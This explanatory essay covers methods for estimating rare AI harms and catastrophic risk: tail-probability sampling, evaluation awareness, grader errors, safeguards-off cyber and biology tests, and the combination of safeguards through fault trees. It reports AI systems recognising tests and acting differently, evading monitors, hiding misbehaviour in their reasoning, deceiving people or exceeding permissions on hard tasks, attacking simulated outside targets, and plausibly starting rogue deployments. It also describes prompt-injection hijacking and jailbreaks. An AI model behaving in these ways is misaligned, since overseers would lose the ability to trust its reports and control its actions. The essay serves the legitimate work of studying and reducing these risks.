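Measuring an elicitation probability by repeating a query is slow if harmful answers are rare, but checking only one answer can miss them. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without any tricks to get round refusals. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times, with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Phi-4, the figure rose from 1% to 27%.

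Their faster method uses importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model that gives harmful answers often, collect its answers, and then correct for how much less likely the original model would have been to give each one. For a query c, the estimate from k answers is

estimated probability = (1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ | c) / q(xᵢ | c)] × h(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th answer, p is the original model's probability of giving it, and q is the unsafe model's probability. These differ from the p and q in the catastrophe formula. The last term, h, is 1 if a judge rates the answer harmful and 0 if not.

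Suppose a query has two harmful answers, A and B. The original model gives A with probability 0.00008 and B with probability 0.00002, so the true chance of a harmful answer is one in 10,000. The unsafe model gives A 40% of the time and B 20% of the time. Among 500 of its answers, about 200 are A, each with a weight of 0.00008/0.4, or 0.0002. About 100 are B, each with a weight of 0.00002/0.2, or 0.0001. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the correct figure. If the assessor had asked the original model 500 times instead, they would have had a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answer.

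Angell and colleagues made their unsafe models by steering. They recorded a model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, took the average difference, and added it to the model's activity as it wrote. Stronger steering produces more harmful answers, but the original model may hardly ever give those answers, which makes the estimate unstable. The researchers therefore blended the steered model with the original, or switched back to the original after the first few words, and searched for the settings with the least error.

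The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and it could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. The evidence is weakest at these low rates because the researchers checked their estimates against only 10,000 ordinary samples per query, in which a harmful answer with a probability of one in 10,000 would appear only about once.

An unsafe model also has to give the kinds of unsafe answers that the tested model might give. If it almost never gave answer B, most runs would miss B and underestimate the total, and nothing in the results would reveal the problem. This is especially concerning if the tested model might misbehave in ways its developers haven't thought of, because they wouldn't know which examples to use for steering.

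Angell and colleagues also found that small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. They had another model rewrite each request 25 times without trying to make it more likely to get one. One request about spreading xenophobic attitudes had roughly a one in a million chance of getting a harmful answer from Phi-4, while a rewrite with nearly the same meaning had a 19% chance. Even an accurate estimate for one query is therefore a poor guide to the model's behaviour on the topic, so assessors need estimates for many queries. Using such a set of estimates, the researchers successfully predicted the worst results on rewrites they had held back.

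### Working inward from mild cases to severe ones

Importance sampling of this kind requires access to a model's weights, which developers of the leading models rarely give to outsiders. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, RARETRAP, that requires only sending prompts and reading the responses. It treats a rare event as the last in a series of less rare ones. If one response in ten is fairly long, one in ten of those is very long, and one in ten of those is extreme, then the probability of an extreme response is one in a thousand.

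The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw 200 random numbers from a bell curve and use a fixed formula to turn them into a prompt of 40 tokens, which are words or parts of words. The formula relies on a second model's numerical map of its vocabulary. This defines the reference distribution exactly, so anyone can reproduce it.
2. Send 1,000 such prompts to the model and score the responses for severity, for example by length.
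3. Keep the 100 most severe cases. The score that separates them from the rest becomes the first threshold, which a random prompt passes about 10% of the time.
4. Make small random changes to the numbers behind those 100 prompts, keeping only changes whose responses still pass the threshold, until there are 1,000 cases again.
5. Repeat with higher thresholds until the target level is within reach, then multiply the probabilities together.

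Eshra and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 for responses of at least 20,000 tokens, which waste computing power. At its high reasoning setting, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the final group reached 20,000. The estimate was therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 3 in 10,000. It took 3,700 queries, and ordinary sampling would have found about one such response in that many. For GPT-5.4 at its highest tested setting, the estimate was 1.3%.

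The team also tested ten open models for very long responses and endless repetition. In the four cases they checked against ordinary sampling, the average estimates agreed with the sampling results. They make no claim about accuracy at much lower probabilities.

The estimates depended heavily on the prompts. The formula can use the vocabulary map of any open model, and each map produces a different reference distribution. The table shows how often four of the models gave responses of at least 20,000 tokens to prompts from their own maps and to prompts from the map of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model.

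| Model tested by Eshra and colleagues | Prompts from its own map | Prompts from Qwen3-0.6B's map |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

The estimate for Nemotron changes by a factor of almost 60, although the model and the behaviour are the same. Neither map consistently gives higher estimates, so a single adjustment can't correct for the difference. The right-hand column allows a fair comparison between models because they were all tested on the same distribution of prompts. But these prompts are strings of tokens chosen by a formula, and few real users write anything like them. A safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn against reading their figures as rates in real use.

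### Users who search for failures

All these estimates assume that future inputs will come from the same distribution as the test inputs. A user trying to cause a failure breaks that assumption by learning from each refusal and trying something else. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts do not cover attackers who adapt.

Even an attacker with little skill can keep trying, so a developer who reports only the success rate for a single attempt understates the risk. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, tried to hijack GPT-6 Astra by hiding instructions in material that the model would read during a task. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time. If the attempts were independent and the scenarios equally difficult, the success rate per attempt would be only about 0.6%.

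### When use differs from the test

Ordinary use changes too. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more over one model's life than between that model and the next, though changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this. New tools are a bigger problem, because old conversations contain no examples of people using them.

Small differences in a task can change the rate of misbehavior as much as a change of users can. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. The model attacked outside targets, all of them simulated, in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). This clarification cut the rate thirtyfold, but a real customer might not think to include it.

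### Tests that fail together

The rule of three assumes that each test is independent, but developers often produce thousands of tests by varying a much smaller number of scenarios. Suppose 10,000 tests consist of 100 variations on each of 100 scenarios, and the scenario alone determines whether the model fails. The assessor then has only 100 independent tests, and the upper bound rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 100. In practice, the variations usually matter somewhat, so the bound falls between these two values.

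Apollo's 20,000 clean runs all used one simulated task. They are strong evidence about how Astra behaves in that task with that explanation in the prompt. For estimating how often the model falsifies data in research generally, they are closer to a single test than to 20,000.

### Graders that miss harm

Nobody can read millions of outputs, so researchers usually have another model grade them. If the grader recognises only half the harmful outputs, 10,000 tests without a flag give an upper bound of 6 in 10,000 on the rate of harmful outputs, instead of 3 in 10,000. If it recognises one in ten, the bound is 30 in 10,000. This correction requires knowing what share of harmful outputs the grader misses, which is hard to measure for the subtle failures that matter most.

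False alarms make harmful outputs look more common than they are. If one output in a million is harmful and the grader wrongly flags one harmless output in a thousand, a million outputs will produce about 1,000 flags, of which about one is real. The raw flag rate would be about a thousand times the true rate of harmful outputs, and someone would have to check every flag to find the real case.

Graders that look for deception often depend on the model's written reasoning, because a dishonest act and an honest mistake can look the same without it. This reasoning is becoming weaker evidence. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to reveal misbehaviour in its reasoning, and that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when told to.

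### Models that recognise tests

A larger test would eventually fix the problem of small samples, but it would not help if the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well in those. Of 10,000 clean tests, only about 100 would show how it behaves in real use, so the upper bound for its real failure rate would again be about 3 in 100. Extreme-value forecasts and importance sampling would fail in the same way, since both start from the model's behaviour on test inputs.

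Current models can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts of both and asked which were which. Accuracy was the chance that a model would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest. These results measure how well models recognise tests when asked directly, not how often they think about it unprompted.

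Standard tests are particularly easy for a model to recognize. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labeled 98.9% to 100% of the records from standard tests as tests, depending on the type of test, compared with only 5.4% of real conversations. It often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Simulated deployment was much harder to recognize, and GPT-5.2 labeled it as a test at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations.

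That advantage may be shrinking. When OpenAI replayed internal coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. In Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it was allowed. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, because the model showed so much awareness of being tested and testing lasted only three days. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator has declined to give any alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

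Removing the cases where a model mentions a test only partly solves the problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models and found that all six distinguished test prompts from real ones to some degree. A model may therefore detect a test without mentioning it.

It's less clear how much this changes behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments with conflicting results. In some, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often a model acted covertly. In others, with open reasoning models, doing so had little or no effect on the models' answers. The bias can also go the other way, because a model may behave worse when it thinks nothing is real. Astra often considered whether the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercises were simulated, and the institute could not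 tell how much this explained Astra's attacks.

Clean tests can still be informative, but these results mean that an assessor cannot treat the rule of three as a bound on real behaviour without separate evidence that the model behaves the same way when it does not suspect a test. The most useful evidence would be a comparison like that of Williams and colleagues, who checked their forecasts against real traffic after release. This works for failures that are common enough to count, but a failure that may happen once in ten million conversations might not be confirmed until it has done severe damage.

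### From harmful outputs to catastrophes

Most of the harmful outputs in these studies are far from catastrophic. Angell and colleagues counted answers to requests such as how to write a deceptive email, and Eshra and colleagues counted responses that were too long or repetitive. An estimate of p therefore has to be combined with evidence about q, including tests of what the model can do with its safeguards removed.

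In principle, researchers could estimate the probability of catastrophic outputs by having the grader flag only those. The Alignment Research Center assumed such a "catastrophe detector" but acknowledged that nobody knew how to build one that would catch most catastrophes and still let a useful model operate. RARETRAP can move from mild cases to severe ones because response length is a single scale, and a response of 8,000 tokens is a step towards one of 20,000. No comparable scale leads from a misleading email to a disaster, so an assessor cannot assume that a model that rarely writes misleading emails is proportionately less likely to contribute to a disaster.

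## Testing what a model can do with its safeguards off

Evaluators can assume that a safeguard has already failed, ask the model directly to carry out the harmful act, and measure how much of it the model can complete. A few dozen attempts may be informative, whereas counting rare spontaneous failures could take billions.

The results help estimate q, the chance that a harmful act becomes a catastrophe, and especially the probability of a catastrophe after a breach. If the engineering assistant can't design anything that could cause a disaster, even when its developer trains it to try, losing its filters for a month matters little. If it can, its safety depends heavily on those filters.

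### Choosing the conditions

The first step is usually to remove the model's refusals, because a model that refuses a dangerous question scores zero on it even if it could have answered. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) give an example from gpt-oss, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. The released version scored zero on a set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained it to comply and to do better at biology, it scored higher than human experts.

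Removing refusals is part of elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. Evaluators may also train the model further, give it better tools or let it try many times. Each of these test setups resembles some real situations but not others.

| Evaluator's choice | Situation it resembles | Situation it does not resemble |
|---|---|---|
| Remove refusals and filters | A filter outage, a reliable trick for getting round refusals, or approved access to a more permissive version | Public use with every safeguard working |
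| Train the model for the harmful task | Theft or open release of the weights | A filter outage, when users still can't alter the model |
| Supply good tools, ample computing power and many attempts | A well-funded attacker, or an agent working inside the developer | A casual user with a chat window |
| Leave out human defenders | A target that nobody is watching | A company with security staff on duty |
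| Start the model inside the target's network | An attacker with a stolen password | An attacker who still has to get in |

Because breaches differ, an assessor needs a separate estimate for each type:

risk from breaches = Σ P(breach of type i) × P(catastrophe if that breach happens)

In the earlier example, the possibility of a month without filters and monitoring added 0.15 percentage points to the assistant's annual risk (a 5% chance of the outage times a 3% chance of a catastrophe if it happened). Suppose there is also a 0.5% chance that someone steals the weights, and a 20% chance of a catastrophe if they do, because the thief can retrain the model. The possibility of theft adds another 0.1 percentage points. A test that only removes refusals helps to estimate the 3% but could badly underestimate the 20%. The risk from a theft also continues after the developer restores the filters,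 because the developer can't recall a stolen copy.

### OpenAI's attack on its own open model

A developer that releases a model's weights has to assume that someone will remove the model's refusals. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI therefore tried to make the larger of the two models as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, which Wallace and colleagues call malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars for computing, who could retrain an existing model but not build a similar one from scratch.

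The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver must break into a system or program to find a hidden piece of text.

The researchers compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of capability. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained gpt-oss was one point better than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and worse on the other three. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

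The cybersecurity training achieved very little. On five simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues expected that a human professional could solve all five. Most of the failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon on a promising approach. The researchers also tried other ways of raising the scores, including having the model choose among several next steps, but none added more than four percentage points.

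OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the model did not reach "High" in either area. METR (2025), an outside reviewer, examined the methods and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI had asked only for changes it could make within 14 business days using data it could obtain, so the review could not recommend work that would take much longer.

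The conclusion relies partly on gpt-oss being generally weaker than o3, which was below "High". If OpenAI had underestimated o3, it would probably have underestimated gpt-oss too. The study also compared gpt-oss with other open models to estimate its marginal risk, which appeared small. This comparison probably overstated gpt-oss's lead, and therefore its marginal risk, because the researchers retrained only their own model.

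They warned against relying on marginal risk alone, because small steps can add up to a dangerous level. If each of ten releases were 5% more capable than the last, on some suitable scale, the tenth would be 63% more capable than the model before the first release, though each developer could describe its own step as small.

The cybersecurity results are out of date for frontier models. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for cybersecurity, and said before releasing GPT-6 Astra that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the next level, "Critical". *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, while Sol solved 34.

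Even the finding about gpt-oss may not last, because a test from 2025 can't show what the model will do with newer tools. The weights haven't changed since August 2025, but Wallace and colleagues tested the model with fairly basic tools. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that by November 2026 attackers were combining cheap, capable open models with widely available hacking software.

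### Zero Energy

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack on its own. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one called The Last Ones, which represented a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure.

The Zero Energy range represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design. Unlike earlier ranges, it contained no deliberate weakness for models to find. The models started with a computer on the network but no login details, and had to work out for themselves how to gain administrative control of the company's research systems.

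*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run. The time and cost figures here come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
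| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An unrelated technical fault ended a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra, so AISI did not count it.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, but it might not always succeed. Reversing the rule of three gives a lower bound of about 78% on its success rate, the rate at which twelve successes in twelve runs would happen 5% of the time. All twelve runs used the same network, so this bound applies only to Zero Energy, and the rate against other companies' networks could be much lower.

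Several conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled their cyber safeguards, and although the network had automated protection, no person or AI system was responding to the attack. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) adds that one group of Windows security features was off for technical reasons and that the software updates dated from before September 2026. The network was also smaller than most companies' networks, with no cloud services or real users, which gave the models less to search but also fewer ways in.

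AISI also made a setup error that gave the models more access to internal systems than intended. The models still had no login details, but AISI treats the results as if an attacker already had a foothold in the network. The test is therefore much better evidence about what the models can do inside a network than about whether they can get into one. In the next version, AISI plans separate tests with and without this foothold.

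The models were also held back by having no human help and no internet access. AISI kept them offline, which was sensible. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from four developers had reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer. Better supporting software or a larger budget might also have improved the results.

Despite the error, AISI thinks the test supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating of both Astra models. A model can meet that threshold by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. The test seems to be stronger evidence that they can do original research than that they can complete every stage of a real attack,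 because the foothold replaced one of the stages.

### Agents inside their own developers

An outside attacker first has to get access to a model, but a developer's own agents already work inside the company. METR studied such agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' unedited written reasoning, and private information about how the companies used and monitored the models.

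In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It assessed whether the agents had the means to start one, the motive to try, and the opportunity to succeed despite the safeguards, whereas AISI assumed the safeguards were gone.

To assess agents' means, METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information about the agents' real work. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

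Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished, but METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment and relied more on incidents, the incentives that training creates, and the companies' own experiments.

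The companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied and METR found weaknesses in it. A METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic, playing a misbehaving model, got around some of the monitoring with modest effort. This exercise probably overstates what a model could have done, because the researcher could plan in private. The models had to reason in writing on hard tasks, and monitors could read that reasoning. METR judged that monitoring the researcher's notes would have exposed the plan almost immediately.

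METR concluded that the agents "plausibly" had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust. They could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. The word "plausibly" does not specify a probability, and METR did not say how often such a deployment would happen.

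The finding about stealth gives some outside support to Anthropic's Claim 1, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. But the assessment ended in March, before either Astra model existed, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

The companies could remove or anonymise details, and they could withdraw silently before approving the use of their private information, but they could not veto the report. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR had unusually good access and stands by its conclusions, but readers can't judge how much the omitted details would have changed their view.

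### What a failed attempt rules out

A model that fails at a dangerous task with its refusals removed, extra training, good tools and no opponents will probably fail in harder conditions too. Such a failure is the best evidence of low risk that a safeguards-off test can give, because it holds even if every safeguard fails. However, it depends on testers having thoroughly elicited the model's abilities.

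Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has some dangerous skill, and the model then fails a test for it. If the test would reveal the skill 95% of the time when it exists, the chance that the model has it falls to about 2%:

(0.30 × 0.05) / (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70) ≈ 0.02

If the test would reveal the skill only half the time, the chance that the model has it falls only to 18%. The model's score is the same in both cases, so the assessor also needs evidence of how reliably the test reveals the skill.

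A test can greatly underestimate what a model can do if the elicitation is weak. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on its first attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

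Wallace and colleagues have stronger evidence that they found a limit, because they tried several methods and gained little from any of them. Even so, they list ways they might have underestimated gpt-oss. Their training data were small and incomplete, and they did not restore the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out before the original training. More attempts could also help. They estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges, which may be feasible for someone working privately but would probably attract attention on a live network.

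GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy is weaker evidence of a limit on its abilities. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing power or different prompts. It is reasonable to conclude that Sol is much less capable than the Astra models, but not that it could never break into such a network.

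### What a successful attempt leaves open

When a model succeeds in a test with its safeguards off, the result shows how severe the consequences could be if the tested conditions occurred, but not how often those conditions will occur. To estimate that, an assessor has to account for the effect of everything the evaluator removed.

Suppose 100 groups a year want to use a model like GPT-6.2 Astra to attack a well-defended company. Say 2% of them get past the safeguards for long enough, 10% of those gain a foothold, and 20% of those avoid the defenders. If the model always succeeds from there, the expected number of successful attacks is

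100 × 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.04 a year

or one every 25 years. If it succeeds only 78% of the time, the lower bound from the twelve runs, the figure is one every 32 years. But if 20% of the groups get past the safeguards instead of 2%, it becomes one every two and a half years. The test narrowed the last step to a small range, yet the answer still depends mostly on the invented numbers. Many successful attacks would also fall far short of a catastrophe.

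OpenAI reports some evidence about the safeguards that AISI switched off. In its tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round refusals, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but about one request in twelve still got past this layer of safeguards. The success rate for a long attack could be higher or lower, because an attacker can rephrase a refused request but may also need many successful requests in a row while the company monitors for suspicious accounts.

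### Whether the tests exaggerate or understate risk

People who think safeguards-off tests exaggerate the risk can cite caveats that AISI itself published. A member of the public using GPT-6.2 Astra faces refusals and monitoring, and the target may have staff who respond to an attack. Thesis9 reasonably concludes that the result does not show that such a user could break into a real company.

Real attacks partly support this. In September 2026, Martin reported that software companies had issued fixes at record rates since June, with no comparable rise in cyberattacks. By late November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, but Martin notes that none exploited new kinds of weakness. Attackers were using AI to exploit familiar faults faster and more cheaply, which requires far less skill than the original research in Zero Energy. But we can't tell from these reports what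 the strongest models would do without safeguards, because few attackers are likely to have had such access.

Barnett and Thiergart argue, by contrast, that a successful test establishes a minimum level of capability, but evaluators have no principled way to establish a maximum. AISI describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling". Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests for misuse could in principle work if evaluators were better than any attacker at finding a model's dangerous abilities. Evaluators may have an advantage because they can retrain the model and use versions without refusals. They would lose that advantage if someone stole the weights, and a government that stole them might have more money and expertise than the evaluators.

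They consider misalignment harder still to test for than human misuse. A human attacker can use only abilities that people can draw out of a model, whereas a misaligned model might use abilities that no evaluator has found. It might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly. Extra training can counter this when people can supply examples of the skill, but it can't teach or reveal a method of attack that no human has thought of.

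The two sides are often talking about different situations. The Zero Energy result is far too pessimistic as a forecast of what ordinary customers will do with GPT-6.2 Astra, but it may be too optimistic as a forecast of what a government could do with stolen weights, because AISI did not test the model alongside skilled human attackers. Even for one situation, the test conditions can skew the forecast both ways. The foothold and missing defenders made Zero Energy easier, the lack of internet access and human help made it harder, and nobody has measured the net effect.

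The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) says the progress of frontier models changes the risk for every organisation. That seems right even if the tests exaggerate the immediate danger. In August 2025, OpenAI could argue that gpt-oss was too weak to cause a catastrophe through hacking, no matter who removed its refusals. It can't argue that for the Astra models, so any claim that they are unlikely to cause one has to rely much more on safeguards, on the defences of likely targets and on how few people would try.

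## Combining safeguards that can fail together

If a model could do severe harm without its safeguards, the chance of a catastrophe depends largely on how often all of them fail in the same case. Developers usually measure each safeguard separately. They might know that a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and that a filter blocks 95% of harmful answers, but not how often both fail on the same request. To combine the separate figures into one, they have to model how the safeguards fit together and make an assumption about whether they tend to fail at the same time.

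### From a harmful request to harm

An **event tree** starts with a dangerous event and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether the safeguard works. Suppose the engineering assistant receives 1,000 requests a year for help disabling the pressure relief on a chemical tank. The model refuses 90% of them, and a filter blocks 95% of the answers the model gives. Monitoring flags 80% of the answers that get past the filter, and staff respond in time to 75% of the flags.

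| Path through the event tree | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| The model refuses | 900 |
| The model answers, but the filter blocks the answer | 95 |
| The answer gets through, monitoring flags it and staff respond in time | 3 |
| The answer gets through and monitoring flags it, but staff respond too late | 1 |
| The answer gets through and monitoring misses it | 1 |

Nothing stops the last two requests, so the failure rate is 2 in 1,000:

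0.10 × 0.05 × (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25) = 0.002

Either the refusal or the filter can stop the harm alone, so we multiply their failure rates to get the chance that both fail. Monitoring and response work only as a pair, so the pair fails if either one does, which happens 40% of the time.

A **fault tree** works backwards from one failure to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Say the filter consists of two classifiers, one that reads requests and misses 20% of harmful ones, and one that reads answers and misses 25%. The filter fails only if both miss. Engineers draw this as an AND gate, and its probability is 0.20 × 0.25, or 5%. Monitoring fails if it is down (5% of the time) or if it misjudges an answer (16% of the time). This is an OR gate, and its probability is 0.05 + 0.16 − (0.05 × 0.16), or about 20%. The subtraction avoids double-counting cases where both faults occur. The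 Union of Concerned Scientists explains in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* that fault trees supply the chance that each safeguard works, which the event tree uses to calculate the likelihood of each path.

As with the factors in Anthropic's assessment, each probability has to be estimated given what has already failed. The filter's 5% miss rate may come from a test on all kinds of harmful request, but the filter matters only for the 100 requests that the model answered, which are probably the best disguised. Suppose the filter would miss 50 of the full 1,000, and 40 of those 50 are among the 100 that the model answered. It then misses 40% of those 100, and the number of requests that get past every safeguard rises from 2 to 16, even though the refusal rate and the filter's overall miss rate haven't changed.

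### A method from nuclear power

**Probabilistic risk assessment** (PRA) applies this approach to a whole system, using event trees and fault trees to estimate how often serious accidents will happen and which faults contribute most. According to its *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses PRA to identify the problems that could most affect public health and safety.

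*Quantitative AI risk assessment*, by the research organisation SaferAI, recounts that nuclear regulators once argued that physical barriers would contain even the worst accident. In 1966, experts recognised that a melting core in a large reactor could breach those barriers, so regulators had to argue instead that such an accident was sufficiently improbable. OpenAI's position on cyberattacks changed similarly between gpt-oss and the Astra models.

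The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, recruited Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to estimate the probability. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Rasmussen proposed to calculate the probabilities of countless chains of component failures and add them up. Stephen Hanauer, an adviser to the Commission, asked in 1972, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

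The resulting *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, also called WASH-1400, attracted so much criticism that the NRC later disavowed its executive summary. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor restored the study's reputation. SaferAI notes that regulators had concentrated on catastrophic failures, but the study had traced much of the risk to seemingly minor events, and the accident developed from such events. The NRC later set a benchmark for core damage of less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation.

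The NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history of the project, says that Atomic Energy Commission officials wanted to convince the public that reactor accidents were very unlikely. An AI developer has a similar interest in a low risk estimate, which is a good reason to check how it combined its estimates before relying on the result.

### Three layers that each fail once in a hundred

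Suppose three safeguards each fail once in 100 attempts. If their failures are independent, all three fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

A **common-cause failure** is the failure of several safeguards at once for one shared reason. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the first guideline on modelling such failures to the 1975 reactor study. In the simplest model, a share β (beta) of each layer's failures has a cause that disables every layer, and the rest are independent. If each layer fails with probability p, then

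P(all three fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]³

Suppose β is 5%. The shared cause then occurs with probability 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.0005. All three layers fail independently with probability 0.0095³, or about 0.0000009. The total is about 5 in 10,000, roughly 500 times the estimate that assumes independence, and almost all of it comes from the shared cause.

| Share of each layer's failures that disables all three (β) | Joint failures per million attempts |
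|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 0.1% | 11 |
| 1% | 101 |
| 5% | 501 |
| 20% | About 2,000 |
| 100% | 10,000 |

Each layer fails once in 100 attempts in every row, so an assessor who tested the layers one at a time could not tell which row applies.

Adding layers does little to reduce the risk if the shared cause disables them too. A fourth layer would cut the estimate that assumes independent failures to one in 100 million, but the true probability that every layer fails would stay at about 5 in 10,000. Halving the frequency of the shared cause would halve that probability, while eliminating every independent fault in all the layers would hardly change it. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on experience at the Large Hadron Collider, likewise notes that when two barriers rarely fail independently, even a comparatively small shared cause can account for most of the risk that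 both fail.

Showing that β is tiny would take a lot of data. The joint failure probability would fall to about two in a million only if shared causes accounted for no more than one in 10,000 of a layer's failures. By the rule of three, an assessor would need to examine 30,000 failures of one layer and find that none had a shared cause. At one failure per 100 attempts, this would take three million attempts.

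The layers are still worth having, because with β at 5%, all three fail together 20 times less often than a single layer fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that extremely high safety typically requires several layers, because no single AI safety technique is dependable enough. But claiming a ten-thousandfold improvement over one layer requires evidence that the layers fail independently.

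### What AI safeguards have in common

AI safeguards can share causes of failure that a list of the safeguards would not show. The examples below use the engineering assistant.

| Shared cause | How it could happen | What it could disable |
|---|---|---|
| One configuration setting | The filter and monitoring both ignore accounts on a list of trusted customers, and an attacker obtains one | Filter and monitoring |
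| Monitor from the same model family | The monitor is a smaller version of the assistant and misunderstands the same technical terms | Refusal and monitoring |
| Shared training data | The training examples for every safeguard omit a new kind of valve | Refusal, filter and monitoring |
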